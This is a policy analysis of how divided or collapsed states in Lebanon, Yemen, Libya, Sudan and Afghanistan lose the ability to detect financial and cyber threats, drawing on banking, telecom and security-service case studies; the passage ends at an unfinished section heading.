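A Lebanese bank cannot settle dollar payments alone, so it keeps an account with a correspondent bank abroad, which moves the money and can see the names attached to the payment. American banks have to assess the foreign bank's business, the purpose of the account and how well the foreign country supervises its banks, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Correspondents are therefore a second set of observers, and the Lebanese budget does not fund their salaries.

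But a correspondent bank can monitor a payment only when another bank sends it. Neither the local supervisor nor the foreign bank can see cash purchases inside Lebanon, which makes the foreign bank less useful as an outside check. Foreign trade is harder to hide. Imports of goods and services equalled 108% of GDP in 2022, or about $23 billion, and few foreign manufacturers accept payment in cash. Much of that money presumably passed through a bank somewhere, even if the bank was not Lebanese.

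Foreign authorities have several times acted before Lebanese ones. In 2011, when Lebanon's banks were still working normally, the US Treasury named the Lebanese Canadian Bank a money-laundering concern and alleged that a drug network linked to Hezbollah had used it. In January 2023 the Treasury imposed sanctions on the economist Hassan Moukalled and his Lebanese-licensed exchange company, CTEX, alleging that it supplied dollars to Hezbollah. The Special Investigation Commission froze their accounts only after the American announcement, and in September 2026 it asked every bank for data on both, Libnanews reported.

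Riad Salamé governed the central bank for thirty years until 2023. In January 2021 Swiss prosecutors asked Lebanon for help with an investigation into him, and Lebanese prosecutors opened their own inquiry a few months later. In March 2022 France, Germany and Luxembourg froze about €120 million of assets in a related case. Salamé denies wrongdoing. As governor he also chaired the Special Investigation Commission, the Lebanese body best placed to notice suspicious payments, including the ones in question, whereas the foreign prosecutors did not answer to him.

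The Salamé case is the best evidence that outsiders can catch what a state misses, but it also shows that they can be slow. Investigators suspect that the payments began in 2002, and European banks with their own reporting duties handled the money for years. The two American cases are weaker evidence that correspondent banking detects such activity, because the Treasury may have relied on informants or intercepted communications. None of the three cases began with a foreign bank noticing a cash payment inside Lebanon. All three are known because foreign authorities announced them, so they do not indicate how many cases both Lebanon and outsiders missed.

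Cash does protect against one kind of threat. A thief who breaks into a Beirut company's computers from another continent cannot take the banknotes in its safe, and neither could an AI system acting over a network. A million dollars in $100 notes weighs about ten kilograms, and somebody has to collect and carry it, which gives the police a person to find. That person could instead exchange the notes for cryptocurrency with a dealer. Anyone can follow the coins on a public ledger, and in 2023 Israel announced that it had seized cryptocurrency from wallets used by Hezbollah. But the ledger lists addresses without names. The dealer who took the cash may be the only person who can link an address to a name, and in Lebanon that could well be one of the money changers whose monitoring the assessors found inadequate.

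## Yemen and Libya: rival governments with duplicate institutions

Yemen has two governments, each with its own central bank, financial intelligence unit and telecommunications ministry, and each treats the other's institutions as illegal. A bank in Yemen can therefore be prosecuted for reporting a suspicious transaction to the wrong office, whereas Lebanese banks knew where to send such reports. Libya has also had several rival bodies claiming the same public functions since 2014, and Sudan acquired a parallel government during its current war.

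The Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen backed by Iran, seized the capital, Sana'a, in September 2014. A Saudi-led coalition intervened in March 2015 to support the ousted government, which is based in the southern port of Aden and is still internationally recognized. About 70% of Yemenis live under Houthi rule. According to the BTI, a governance index published by a German foundation, the war has divided or duplicated institutions including the administration, parliament, central bank and currency. The index also finds that ministries and local offices still function to some extent under whoever controls them. Much of the damage therefore comes from how the two sets of offices deal with each other.

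### How one central bank became two

Yemen's central bank ran out of money while it was still a single institution in Sana'a. Oil exports, its main source of foreign currency, had ended. Traders and wealthy families lost faith in the commercial banks and withdrew about 300 billion rials in the first half of 2016, according to *Revitalizing Yemen's Banking Sector*, a paper from the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni think tank. The government also stopped the central bank from ordering new notes from foreign printers. In August or September 2016 (the think tank's studies differ), the bank ended regular salary payments to most of the 1.2 million people on the public payroll. The payments stopped shortly before the bank split, or as it did, so the split cannot have been the only cause.

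In September 2016 President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi ordered the headquarters of Yemen's central bank to move to Aden, without first securing staff, archives or reserves for the new office. The Sana'a Center's *Bridging the Divide* describes how Sana'a kept the buildings, the files, most of the employees and the head offices of most commercial banks. Aden gained international recognition, the right to print notes abroad and control of Yemen's access to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The internationally recognised central bank therefore lacked the files and most of the staff needed to recognise an unusual payment. Its SWIFT connection also lapsed for months before Aden restored it in April 2017.

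The authorities in Aden then printed large quantities of new notes to pay salaries in their own territory. Houthi security agencies first pressed traders to refuse the notes, and around the start of 2020 the Houthi authorities banned them, which left the country with two currencies, both called the rial. By the end of June 2024, a dollar cost 1,827 new rials in Aden and 539 old rials in Sana'a. Aden's rate was about 1,620 in January 2026, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *Yemen's central bank withdraws the licences of seven exchange firms* (2026), while the World Bank puts the Houthi rate near 535.

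The Yemeni rial now has different exchange rates in Aden and Sana'a, so an investigator has to know where a sum was counted. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports a UN estimate that Yemen's telecom sector earns more than 150 billion rials, "about $92 million". That conversion uses the Aden rate. At the Sana'a rate, which applies where the main companies have their headquarters, the revenue is worth about $280 million.

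### Opposite orders to the same bank

Most banks have customers on both sides of the front line, so they answer to both supervisors. The table compares some of the rival orders, based on the Sana'a Center's studies.

| Subject | Order from Aden | Order from Sana'a |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Hand in notes from before 2016 (May 2024) | Do not use notes printed since then (January 2020) |
| Import finance | Deposit cash to back a trader's purchase (2018) | Use cheques, and get approval before sending large sums of cash to Aden (2018) |
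| Transfers from abroad | Pay out in the currency sent (May 2024) | Pay out in Saudi riyals (March 2024) |
| Transaction data | Share it if you want to buy dollars at auction (November 2022) | Share nothing with Aden (May 2024) |
| Head office | Move to Aden within 60 days (April 2024) | Stay, or risk arrests and seizures |

Each side can carry out its threats. In February 2019 Houthi security men raided the headquarters of Tadhamon, then Yemen's largest bank by assets, and arrested its treasury director and two other employees. Banking sources told the Sana'a Center that the raid and arrests were partly punishment for arranging import finance through Aden. If Aden blacklists a bank, that bank can lose its foreign partners and its access to dollars.

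The dispute became much worse in 2024. On 30 March the Sana'a central bank announced a new 100-rial coin, which it said would only replace worn-out notes. Aden called the coin counterfeit, and the United States, the European Union, Britain and France condemned it (Thamer, 2024, *Coin Rollout Sparks a New War in Yemen*). Three days later Aden ordered the banks to move. An economist told the Associated Press that none met the deadline, some because they feared Houthi punishment (ABC News, *Fight for control of Yemen's banks between rebels, government*).

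On 30 May Aden blacklisted six Sana'a banks, accusing them of breaking anti-money-laundering rules. Sana'a banned 13 Aden-based banks the next day, and its central bank said they had been sharing data with hostile states, according to Central Banking's *Clash between Yemen's central banks escalates*. Supervisors ordinarily punish banks for failing to report information, but Sana'a punished these banks for allegedly sharing it.

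Aden later cancelled its measure after outside mediation, according to The Hans India's *Yemeni banks headquartered in Sanaa to relocate to Aden*. In March 2025 the United States designated the Houthis a foreign terrorist organisation, and several Sana'a banks decided to move after all. They have fared unevenly. Al-Kuraimi, which has the widest branch network, split its operations into two systems, one for each zone, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported in May 2026. The International Bank of Yemen was close to bankruptcy. A Sana'a court advertised auctions of Tadhamon's land, and Aden declared any sale void and warned that buyers could be put on sanctions lists.

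Al-Kuraimi's solution is sensible for a bank that wants to survive. But it removes one of the last places where a single compliance officer could see a customer's business on both sides of the line, unless someone at the bank still reads both sets of records.

### How a report gets lost

Yemen's rival central banks, in Sana'a and Aden, both invoke the country's law against money laundering, and each has an office that acts as the financial intelligence unit. In late May 2024 the Sana'a unit forbade banks to give any information to Aden and threatened offenders with a charge of "communicating with the aggression", according to the Sana'a Center's *Sana'a Introduces New Currency in Central Bank Face-off*. In October 2026 Aden ordered banks to freeze the assets of 135 people and entities linked to the Houthis and to report all their accounts and transfers to its own unit, according to Yeni Şafak's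 *Yemen's central bank freezes assets of 135 Houthi-linked individuals*. If the 2024 ban still stands, a compliance officer in Sana'a who obeyed Aden's order would violate it.

Suppose a trader sends 30 transfers a month, half from branches in Aden and half from branches in Sana'a, and the financial intelligence unit in each city examines any customer who makes more than 20. A single national unit would examine him. Each of the two units sees only 15 transfers, so neither examines him, even though both have applied the rule correctly.

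The units would struggle to combine their lists even if they wanted to. Identity cards issued in the two zones carry different numbers and codes, although the central database remains in Sana'a, according to The New Arab's *How the Houthis control Yemen's key digital infrastructure* (2026). The government in Aden also refuses passports issued in Houthi areas. Matching a customer across the two lists may therefore depend on how a common name is spelled.

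When the Sana'a unit lost international recognition, foreign agencies stopped sharing information about money laundering with Yemen, the Sana'a Center found in 2019. A foreign analyst who wants to know who controls an account in Sana'a can write to Aden, but officials there may have no access to the account. Officials in Sana'a could look it up, but the analyst's office doesn't recognise theirs. Some foreign companies now rely on Aden's approval. In 2024 MoneyGram and Saudi Arabia's Al-Rajhi Bank began to ask their Yemeni partners for a certificate from Aden stating that it did not object to the relationship.

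Much of Yemen's money has left the banks. During the war, money exchangers became the main holders of deposits and the main source of credit for traders, according to ACAPS (2022), a humanitarian analysis group. The Sana'a Center estimates that exchangers and informal transfer networks handle billions of dollars a year, and says the two central banks undercut each other's attempts to control them. The central bank in Aden has since regained some control, though only within its own zone. It requires exchange firms to install electronic monitoring linked to its own system, and in January 2026 it closed seven of them after inspections. Its currency rose by more than 44% within weeks in mid-2025, which the Sana'a Center's *Rial Surges Under Revitalized Central Bank* (2025) attributes to tighter control of speculation and imports.

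### One gateway and two ministries

The telephone and internet networks divided less evenly than the banks. TeleYemen, the state company that runs the country's main international internet gateways, and YemenNet, the dominant internet provider, both answer to the telecommunications ministry in Sana'a. Mobile operators were harder to hold together. The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group that wants sanctions on Houthi telecom officials, traces what happened to the three largest, which together had more than 90% of subscribers:

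- Yemen Mobile, with 40% of the market, stayed under Houthi control. The government banned repairs and upgrades to its equipment in government areas.
- Sabafon, with 28%, moved to Aden in 2020, partly to escape wiretapping. A second company with the same name carried on in Sana'a, and customers of the two cannot ring each other.
- MTN Yemen, with 27%, changed hands in November 2021 for one Emirati dirham, about 25 US cents. The buyer had existed for roughly two weeks. The company now operates from Sana'a as YOU, and the government has banned it.

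Which government has power over the network therefore depends on the type of decision. Officials in Sana'a can order YemenNet to block a website, and they can cut service to a province that the government controls. Aden's ministry can license or ban companies in its own territory and refuse them spare parts, but it cannot make a Sana'a engineer restore a line. Its alternative provider, Aden Net, launched in 2018 and still has limited coverage. The ministry did not begin its first full field survey of masts, exchanges and fibre in government areas until May 2026, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported, so for most of the war it had no current inventory of the equipment it was supposed to protect.

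Like the analyst in Amsterdam, a foreign security team that traces an attack to a Yemeni internet address must work out which government to contact. The researcher Fahmi Al-Baheth told The New Arab that the international bodies that manage telecommunications and internet addresses treat Yemen as one legal entity and deal with the centres that work. In practice those centres are in Sana'a, so network engineers deal with Sana'a, while foreign banks deal with the internationally recognised government in Aden. Investigating an attack that involved both a stolen payment and a hijacked server would require answers from both cities, and the authorities in each may be unwilling to consult the other.

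Air traffic control works the same way. On 1 February 2026 the control centre in Sana'a, which the UN's civil aviation agency recognises, ordered a flight from Jeddah to stay out of Yemeni airspace. The flight was bound for Mokha, a town the government held at the time. It did not land there, and 152 people waited for it on the tarmac.

### Good surveillance and poor defence

Control of the networks lets the Houthi authorities watch people closely. An operator holds records of who called whom, when, and near which mast, and can listen to ordinary calls. YemenNet already had web-filtering software from the Canadian company Netsweeper before the war. In 2015 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the Houthis had extended its use to block the websites of critical news outlets, opposition parties and foreign broadcasters such as Al Jazeera. UN experts reported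 in 2022 that TeleYemen had bought equipment able to inspect the content of internet traffic. The Counter Extremism Project believes the company uses it, but bases this mainly on an unconvincing denial.

After taking towns south of the city of Taiz in 2026, the Houthis told village elders to report regularly on residents' movements and visitors, and held the elders responsible for any hostile activity they failed to report, according to the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. They also confiscated Starlink satellite terminals, which carry internet traffic the Houthis cannot monitor.

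Surveillance like this looks for known people, numbers, words and websites. Defending a network instead requires listing every machine, installing updates, learning what normal traffic looks like and persuading victims to come forward. The same inspection equipment could help find malicious traffic if somebody set it up to do so. But a hospital manager in Sana'a whose computers behave strangely has good reason not to invite the authorities in to read the files. Villagers are likely to notice a stranger within days, while a program that copies the clinic's records might run undetected for a long time.

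The warring parties' accusations suggest more certainty about how badly the networks are defended than the evidence supports. Sources outside the conflict support the claim that the networks are old and damaged. The BTI reports that the war has damaged or destroyed about a quarter of telecom assets, and that double taxation and import restrictions make the sector increasingly fragile. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports average mobile speeds below one megabit per second, compared with more than 30 worldwide. But none of this evidence shows how secure the networks are, including how often operators update their software or whether they detect intruders.

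In 2023 the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, as summarised by the Counter Extremism Project, described hackers who sent spyware to the phones of journalists, aid workers and political representatives on the anti-Houthi side. The hackers ran the operation through addresses belonging to the Houthi-controlled telecom corporation, and Recorded Future concluded that they were probably pro-Houthi. If so, the network's managers may have tolerated the operation. If outsiders were responsible, the managers presumably missed it, which would support the claim of weak defence. Either way, a victim who wanted the servers shut down would have had to ask that same corporation.

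Telephone and internet services failed across much of Taiz province during heavy fighting in October 2026. The outage showed how hard it is to establish even basic facts when the engineers who could read the equipment logs work for one of the warring parties. The government accused the Houthis of cutting services deliberately and of using civilian networks to support drones and missiles, and it appealed to the UN and its telecommunications agency, according to Infobae's *Gobierno yemení acusa a hutíes de cortar comunicaciones en Taiz* (2026). Lebanon24 noted that the government offered no independent technical evidence of military use, and that Houthi media were reporting air strikes on telecom sites in other provinces. Asharq Al-Awsat, which has little sympathy for the Houthis, said the cause was unclear.

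### Libya: a split that both sides had reason to limit

Libya's institutions began to divide in 2014, when rival parliaments and governments formed in the western capital, Tripoli, and in the east. The eastern branch of the central bank broke away under its own governor and ordered dinar notes from a Russian state printer. The Libyan Investment Authority, which manages the country's foreign savings, had rival chairmen while it was suing Goldman Sachs and Société Générale in London. In 2015 the High Court in London appointed receivers to run the lawsuits because the judges could not be sure whose instructions to follow. Rival appointees also contested the state holding company that owns Libya's main telephone and internet operators.

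The two branches of Libya's central bank announced their reunification in August 2023. A year later the Presidential Council in Tripoli tried to replace the governor, Sadiq al-Kabir, who had held the post since 2011. Armed men abducted the bank's head of information technology and released him the same day. Kabir left the country and said foreign banks had suspended dealings with the central bank. The eastern government, which rejected his dismissal, shut oilfields, and national output fell by roughly half within days. UN mediators brokered an agreement between the two sides in late September 2024. The eastern-based parliament confirmed Naji Issa as the new governor, and oil production resumed in early October.

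Libya's central bank crisis took weeks to resolve, whereas Yemen's central bank has been divided for ten years. The most likely reason is that Libya's two sides share a source of income. The country's oil revenue passes through the central bank in Tripoli, and salaries in the east depend on it as much as those in the west, so neither side could leave foreign banks unsure for long about who was in charge. In Yemen, each side has its own income. The Houthis collect customs duties and telecom revenue, and the government in Aden receives deposits from Saudi Arabia. Libya's agreement settled who ran the central bank but left both governments in place, so a new dispute over the post could cause another crisis.

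### When two watchers see more than one

Duplication can also help. If two offices each noticed half of all suspicious payments, independently and across the whole country, together they would notice 75%. A rival office is also harder to silence. In Lebanon, the central bank governor under investigation chaired the unit that should have examined the payments. Officials in Sana'a would have no reason to protect a governor in Aden and strong reason to publish what they knew.

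Yemen meets few of these conditions. The two units watch different territory, so together they cover domestic payments as a single national unit would, except for a gap along the front line. Their motives also distort what they look for. The Sana'a unit ordered the seizure of all Tadhamon's assets in 2021 without giving a reason, according to Yeni Şafak's Turkish edition, and Aden's freeze in 2026 targeted its enemy's officials and businessmen. The Sana'a Center's accounts describe many bans and seizures, but no case in which one unit caught an ordinary criminal whom the other had missed. Each side's accusations against the other are useful as leads, but they are weak evidence.

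One shared system survived. In 2022 Aden told banks to connect to SWIFT Scope, a service that lets a central bank monitor its banks' international payment messages. All but three complied, and the Houthi authorities allowed it because the banks would otherwise have lost their international links. Aden could therefore monitor international payments even when they began in Sana'a, but Sana'a kept the local records that explain them. The Sana'a Center proposed a trade to bring the two sets of information together. The IMF's support would release some of the foreign currency that the banks could not reach, and in return Sana'a would let the banks share their data with Aden. Both sides would have had to promise not to use the data as a weapon. The Sana'a unit's ban on sharing information came about a year later.

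## Sudan: a war that took the capital's ministries and networks

Sudan's war began in the capital, among the ministries, whereas in Yemen and Libya rival politicians divided institutions that were still standing. On 15 April 2023 fighting broke out in Khartoum between the Sudanese army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force led by his former deputy, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The two men had staged a coup together in 2021. In the war between them, the state lost its offices and its telephone networks, and each loss had a different effect on its ability to detect threats.

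### What the state kept in Khartoum

Khartoum housed the national ministries and the main data centres of the three large mobile operators, Zain, Sudani and MTN. The RSF held the area around the data centres from the first day of the war, according to Radio Dabanga's *RSF denies being behind communication blackout in Sudan*. Senior officials fled, and the army-led government settled in Port Sudan, on the Red Sea coast. *Internet Lifeline Sudan*, a paper by Lanfranchi, Yassien and Elmurtada (2024) for the Dutch think tank Clingendael, describes how the government moved offices and servers there.

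*Sudan's War Beyond the Battlefield* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Khartoum's civil registry, tax collection and municipal services stopped almost completely, and that both armies looted courtrooms, land registries and local government offices or turned them into barracks. The essay calls this a deliberate strategy to remove any competing authority, but it offers little evidence of intent, and soldiers also occupy offices because they are large and solid. Its description of RSF-held neighbourhoods in Khartoum better fits the first two years of the war, because the army retook much of the city in early 2025.

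A bribed clerk in Lebanon could put a false entry into a registry, but looting a registry leaves no entries to check. If two families then produce deeds to the same house, nobody can compare either deed with the original file, and the family with the more convincing deed may win, even if it is forged.

Part of the identity system survived in Port Sudan, where officials continued to issue passports. Mohamed Suleiman Atim, a newspaper editor from the Darfur city of El Fasher, recovered his national identity card in Port Sudan after the RSF captured his city in October 2025, according to Pan-African News Wire's *Three Years of Silence* (2026). He had to travel to the other side of the country, but officials there could apparently still confirm who he was.

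### Darfur loses its networks first

In much of the country, the telephone networks kept working longer than the ministries did. The main data centre ran for months amid the fighting, while technicians carried fuel to the masts. Lanfranchi and colleagues suggest that both armies may have wanted the service for their own use.

Darfur, in the west, fared worse. According to a telecom expert quoted by Madibu in *Three years of blackouts in western Sudan*, the lasting loss of coverage in Darfur, neighbouring Kordofan and parts of central Sudan began in July 2023. People in the Darfur city of Nyala wrote letters and took them to the bus station, where the transport office sent them on to other towns. A nurse there who noticed an unfamiliar fever might have had to send her warning the same way.

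Who caused the outages is disputed. The telecom regulator blamed burned masts, vandalised cables, power cuts and a lack of fuel, while the RSF blamed army air strikes. The expert quoted by Madibu repeats an unconfirmed claim that the army ordered the cuts. The expert also suggests that, because taxes take about 40% of telecom revenue, each side gains by stopping service where the other would collect them. Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026) reports that Burhan ordered the networks shut from the outset. But most networks outside the west ran for another ten months, so any such order either covered only some areas or failed.

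The RSF let Zain's engineers restore service in Nyala in September 2023, and part of the network in El Geneina, near the border with Chad, came back in November. These repairs support the company's claim that it needed safe access, but they don't rule out deliberate cuts elsewhere.

### The blackout of February 2024

The outage then spread to almost the whole country.

- **2 February.** Sudani and MTN went down. Monitors recorded a sharp fall in connectivity at about 4:30 p.m., according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan experiences widespread internet outage amidst war and accusation* (2024).
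- **4–5 February.** Zain failed in Port Sudan for about a day. The regulator accused the RSF of shutting the other operators' data centres and forcing Zain's technicians to cut off the city. The RSF denied it.
- **7 February.** Zain, the last of the three, went offline. Only landlines still worked, according to Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout*.
- **12 February.** Sudani's engineers restored part of its service from a backup data centre in Port Sudan, as Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s internet partially restored* (2024) reported.
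- **19 February.** Khartoum and the farming state of El Gezira, south of the capital, were still cut off.
- **11 April.** MTN was reportedly still out across the country, according to Internet Society's *Telcos Struggle to Restore Mobile Coverage Two Months After Internet Blackout* (2024).
- **May.** All three operators had restored full service, according to EUAA's *Communication and media presence* (2025), a report from the European Union's asylum agency. This cannot mean the whole country, because Darfur remained largely cut off and a blackout in Wad Madani, the capital of El Gezira, lasted until January 2025.

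Zain's managing director, El Fateh Orwa, said in Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan* that the RSF had switched off the generators at his company's data centre because it believed Zain had cut off Darfur on purpose. Sources cited in The News International's *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* said that RSF soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers restored service in Darfur. A former Zain engineer denied that there was any such threat. The RSF's legal adviser said that the RSF had held the telecom buildings since the war began and could have cut service on the first day. That is a weak defence, because the alleged motive arose after that day.

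Orwa is a security-service general and not a neutral source, but the way service returned supports his account. Sudani recovered ten days after its failure by using a different data centre, which suggests that the fault lay in the buildings the RSF held. The RSF is therefore the most likely cause, although its motives are less certain.

Lanfranchi and colleagues estimate that almost 30 million of Sudan's roughly 45 million people were left without phone calls or internet. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political freedom, reports about 14 million internet users that month. If both figures are right, roughly 16 million people lost only phone calls.

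Millions of Sudanese could reach their money only through Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's mobile app, according to an AFP report in TRT World's *Smuggled Starlink dishes bring internet lifeline in war-torn Sudan*. Customers bought goods such as flour by sending money from one phone to another, which was impossible without a connection. In parts of Khartoum, dealers charged up to 30% to turn bank transfers into cash. Many emergency response rooms, the neighbourhood volunteer groups that supplied food and medicine, had to stop work. In Port Sudan, the regulator described a complete paralysis of passport offices and banking.

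App payments leave a record, so Sudan's banks kept information that Lebanon's banks lost when people paid in cash. But anyone who controlled the generators could shut down the networks that app payments depended on. Radio Dabanga's *Bankak outages disrupt Sudan’s digital payments and markets* (2026) reported that the payment app Bankak was still failing intermittently.

All three operators failed within six days because one armed force held their data centres, though the operators too had looked like independent systems. Sudani and Zain then built new centres in Port Sudan, a city that RSF drones attacked for six days in May 2025. Lanfranchi and colleagues had recommended several smaller data centres around the country.

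### Shutdowns in 2025 and 2026

The authorities have also cut services deliberately. The EU-funded *Sudan Country Focus Report* (2025) lists shutdowns during school and university examinations from 7 to 10 July 2025 and a nationwide block on WhatsApp calls from 25 July. The government could order operators to cut services elsewhere even though it could not restore service in Nyala. In West Darfur, RSF officials also ended Zain's service a few months before February 2026. A Zain employee told Madibu that the company could restore it immediately if the officials agreed.

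Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, went down across Sudan on 8–9 November 2025, during heavy fighting. The cause remains unclear. The same EU-funded report lists the outage among the tools both armies used to control information, but neither army runs the satellites.

### Starlink and what the regulator lost

A Starlink terminal connects a small dish directly to a satellite, so it needs electricity but no local mast or data centre. Old American sanctions meant nobody could activate one in Sudan, so buyers activated terminals in other countries and smuggled them in through Libya, Chad, South Sudan and Eritrea. By July 2023 a kit in El Fasher cost 3 million Sudanese pounds, plus $160 a month. Most people paid by the hour to use a shared dish, at a price of 1,000 to 3,000 pounds in February 2024 (about $0.85 to $2.50 at the street exchange rate).

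The army-led government banned the terminals in December 2023, when RSF soldiers were already making money from them. In one village, soldiers set up a dish in the square each morning and left in the evening with the takings. In another, they collected 150,000 pounds a day, about $140, from the owner of an internet café. Two months after the ban, the army announced that it would give dishes to residents of Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. By 2026 Starlink had reached Darfur villages that had never had mobile coverage, and a merchant there told Madibu that trade with Chad and South Sudan was almost normal.

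The regulator can give Zain orders because Zain needs a licence from it. It has no such power over SpaceX, which doesn't officially offer Starlink in Sudan. In 2026 the broadcaster Sky News Arabia reported that users in several army-held cities could not open its website on mobile networks, while some in Port Sudan could still open it over Starlink. The broadcaster has a grievance against the government, which suspended its licence in 2024, but users in several cities gave the same account.

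The regulator also can no longer tell who is online. A terminal may belong to somebody in another country, and dozens of strangers may share it. SpaceX can presumably see the account and the dish's location, but that would not identify who sent a particular message. SpaceX did not answer AFP's questions about Sudan.

For many Sudanese, escaping the regulator was a gain. Intelligence agencies had long used their access to the operators' networks to watch citizens, and Freedom House scored the regulator's independence zero out of four. A regulator employee told Sky News Arabia that senior military and security bodies had ordered the block on its website. But Starlink users faced a different kind of surveillance. Both armies make arrests at checkpoints and Starlink points, often after searching people's phones, according to UN findings cited by CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks restrictions on civil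 society.

### Two administrations

In Nairobi on 23 February 2025, the RSF and its allies signed a charter for a rival government, which they announced on 26 July. Dagalo took office as head of its presidential council on 30 August. The United Nations, the African Union, the European Union, the Arab League and the East African bloc IGAD refuse to recognise it, but they met its delegates on 25 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Paramilitary Allies Demand Neutrality* (2026).

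In November 2026 the rival government dissolved the local administrations the RSF had created in 2024, ordered them to hand over records, seals and money, and appointed governors for the five Darfur states and West Kordofan, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Paramilitary Names 6 State Governors* (2026). The order implies that these offices had kept some files. But the *Sudan Country Focus Report* found no functioning administration in RSF areas in 2025, and said that commanders had replaced the courts. The new governors may not last, because the army was advancing in West Darfur a month before the RSF named a governor there, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

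The army-led government, under Prime Minister Kamil Idris, runs ministries and holds Sudan's UN seat. In September 2026 the United States said that neither side was a legitimate constitutional government, but The Levant Files' *Who Governs Sudan If Washington Recognises Neither Side?* (2026) notes that Washington can still deal with Burhan's officials on aid and diplomacy. By November The Rio Times located the army-led government in Khartoum, so at least some offices have presumably returned from Port Sudan.

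Foreign agencies therefore have an official contact in Sudan, but it cannot investigate anything in Nyala. Aid groups may see more, but each side has its own agency to control them. Both agencies delay travel permits, so a team that hears of something unusual may have to wait for permission to investigate.

### What still worked

Intelligence work continued because the army and the RSF each had its own communications network, which the blackout did not affect. Army intelligence monitored social media to find and arrest emergency response room volunteers, and the RSF reportedly used spyware to hack activists' phones. Since October 2025, the law in army-held areas has allowed investigators to search devices without a warrant. Like the Houthis, both sides use surveillance mainly to find suspected enemies.

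The volunteers were probably better placed to notice something new because they were in contact with hungry and sick people every day. But they depended on the public networks and had good reason to avoid both armies. In El Fasher they helped organise services during the siege, while researchers abroad followed the city's destruction by satellite.

The table gives a rough picture of how far the detection chain worked in each area.

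| Area | Observe and recognise | Report | Authorise and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Sudan, the east and north | Relocated ministries and army intelligence | Usually possible, except during shutdowns | Possible, mostly by decree and for security matters |
| Khartoum and El Gezira, 2023 to early 2025 | Residents and volunteers, few officials | Cut off for weeks, and in Wad Madani for a year | Mostly armed forces |
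| RSF-held Darfur | Residents, volunteers and remaining clinics | Little or no mobile service, then shared Starlink dishes | RSF commanders, without working courts |

### Lost networks and lost offices

From 7 to 12 February 2024, no mobile operator worked in Port Sudan. Officials were still at their desks, but work that needed the internet stopped and could not resume until Sudani's engineers restored the connection. Khartoum's looted registries are much harder to replace, because a new data centre cannot recover paper files that nobody copied.

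Losing a network also limits threats that depend on it, much as cash did in Lebanon. While Nyala was offline in 2023, neither a scammer abroad nor an AI system operating over the internet could have reached its residents' phones. Losing a registry or court gives no such protection. Forgers and smugglers can work without the internet, and a virus can spread even when nobody is counting patients.

Starlink reconnected Darfur to the internet, but the region's government offices have not been restored. Someone in Nyala who loses money to a false message while using a shared dish has no working court to turn to, and the regulator has no record of the dish. Darfur is probably more exposed to online threats than it was during the blackout, although its residents are much better off because they can receive money and call their families. A remote attacker still has little to take over, because most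 people there have only a phone and a bank account.

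## Afghanistan 2021: the security services dissolve and their databases change hands

Many of the Afghan government's records survived its fall, whereas looters in Sudan left many registries useless to everyone. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that had fought the Afghan government for nearly twenty years, entered Kabul in August 2021 and took over ministries that had stored the names, home addresses and fingerprints of soldiers, police officers and judges. By then the security services had fallen apart, partly because the foreign technicians they depended on had gone home.

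The fullest account of the collapse is *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog over aid spending. The Pentagon and the State Department denied SIGAR access to their staff, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials, many of whom had reason to blame the president they had served or the Americans who had left.

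### Ten days in August

The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021. Within ten days they held 33 of the 34 provinces, including Kabul, which President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August. Panjshir, the last province, fell in early September. By the day Ghani left, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on the Afghan security forces, which by its count had about 300,000 soldiers and police.

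The collapse was less sudden than the ten days make it look. Taliban fighters had spent more than a year cutting roads and surrounding cities, and the government had lost roughly half of its districts by late July. After two decades of fighting the Taliban, the government knew them well, but it knew much less about the condition of its own army.

### What could not run without foreign technicians

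In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops and contractors. American air strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement. The Afghan air force had to make up for the lost American strikes with aircraft that its own mechanics could not keep flying.

A few years earlier, the Afghan air force had been closer to maintaining its aircraft without outside help. In 2017 American advisers expected Afghans to do all the maintenance on their Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters by 2019. But the United States was already replacing the Mi-17s with more complex American Black Hawks, partly because of its dispute with Russia over Crimea, and the advisers moved the date for self-sufficiency to 2030 at the earliest. The Pentagon pointed out in 2020 that American military aviation also uses contractors. SIGAR called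 the comparison faulty because the Afghans, unlike the American military, relied on foreign contractors.

Three-quarters of the contracted mechanics left between April and June 2021. Until then they could repair a damaged Black Hawk within a day, but afterwards it had to go to Dubai for weeks or months, according to Haibatullah Alizai, the last army chief. Sami Sadat, the general who commanded the defence of Helmand province, said that 60% of the Black Hawks were out of service within months. The air force still carried out 491 strikes in June, using aircraft that were overdue for servicing. Many isolated checkpoints received food and ammunition only by air, so soldiers there ran out of both.

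The army also lost track of its own stores. Contractors ran the inventory database, and the United States limited Afghan access to it for fear of corruption. Field units kept separate records on paper. Former ministers and generals told SIGAR that once the contractors left, officials had almost no way to look up what the depots held. They may overstate the loss, because American officials admitted that the database was generally incomplete, and 41% of local arms depots did not use it.

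Ghani apparently did not know how much his forces depended on the Americans. When commanders reported that they carried out 95% of operations independently, he assumed that this included supply and reconnaissance, according to an official close to him. The Americans were still providing nearly all of both.

### Soldiers who existed only on paper

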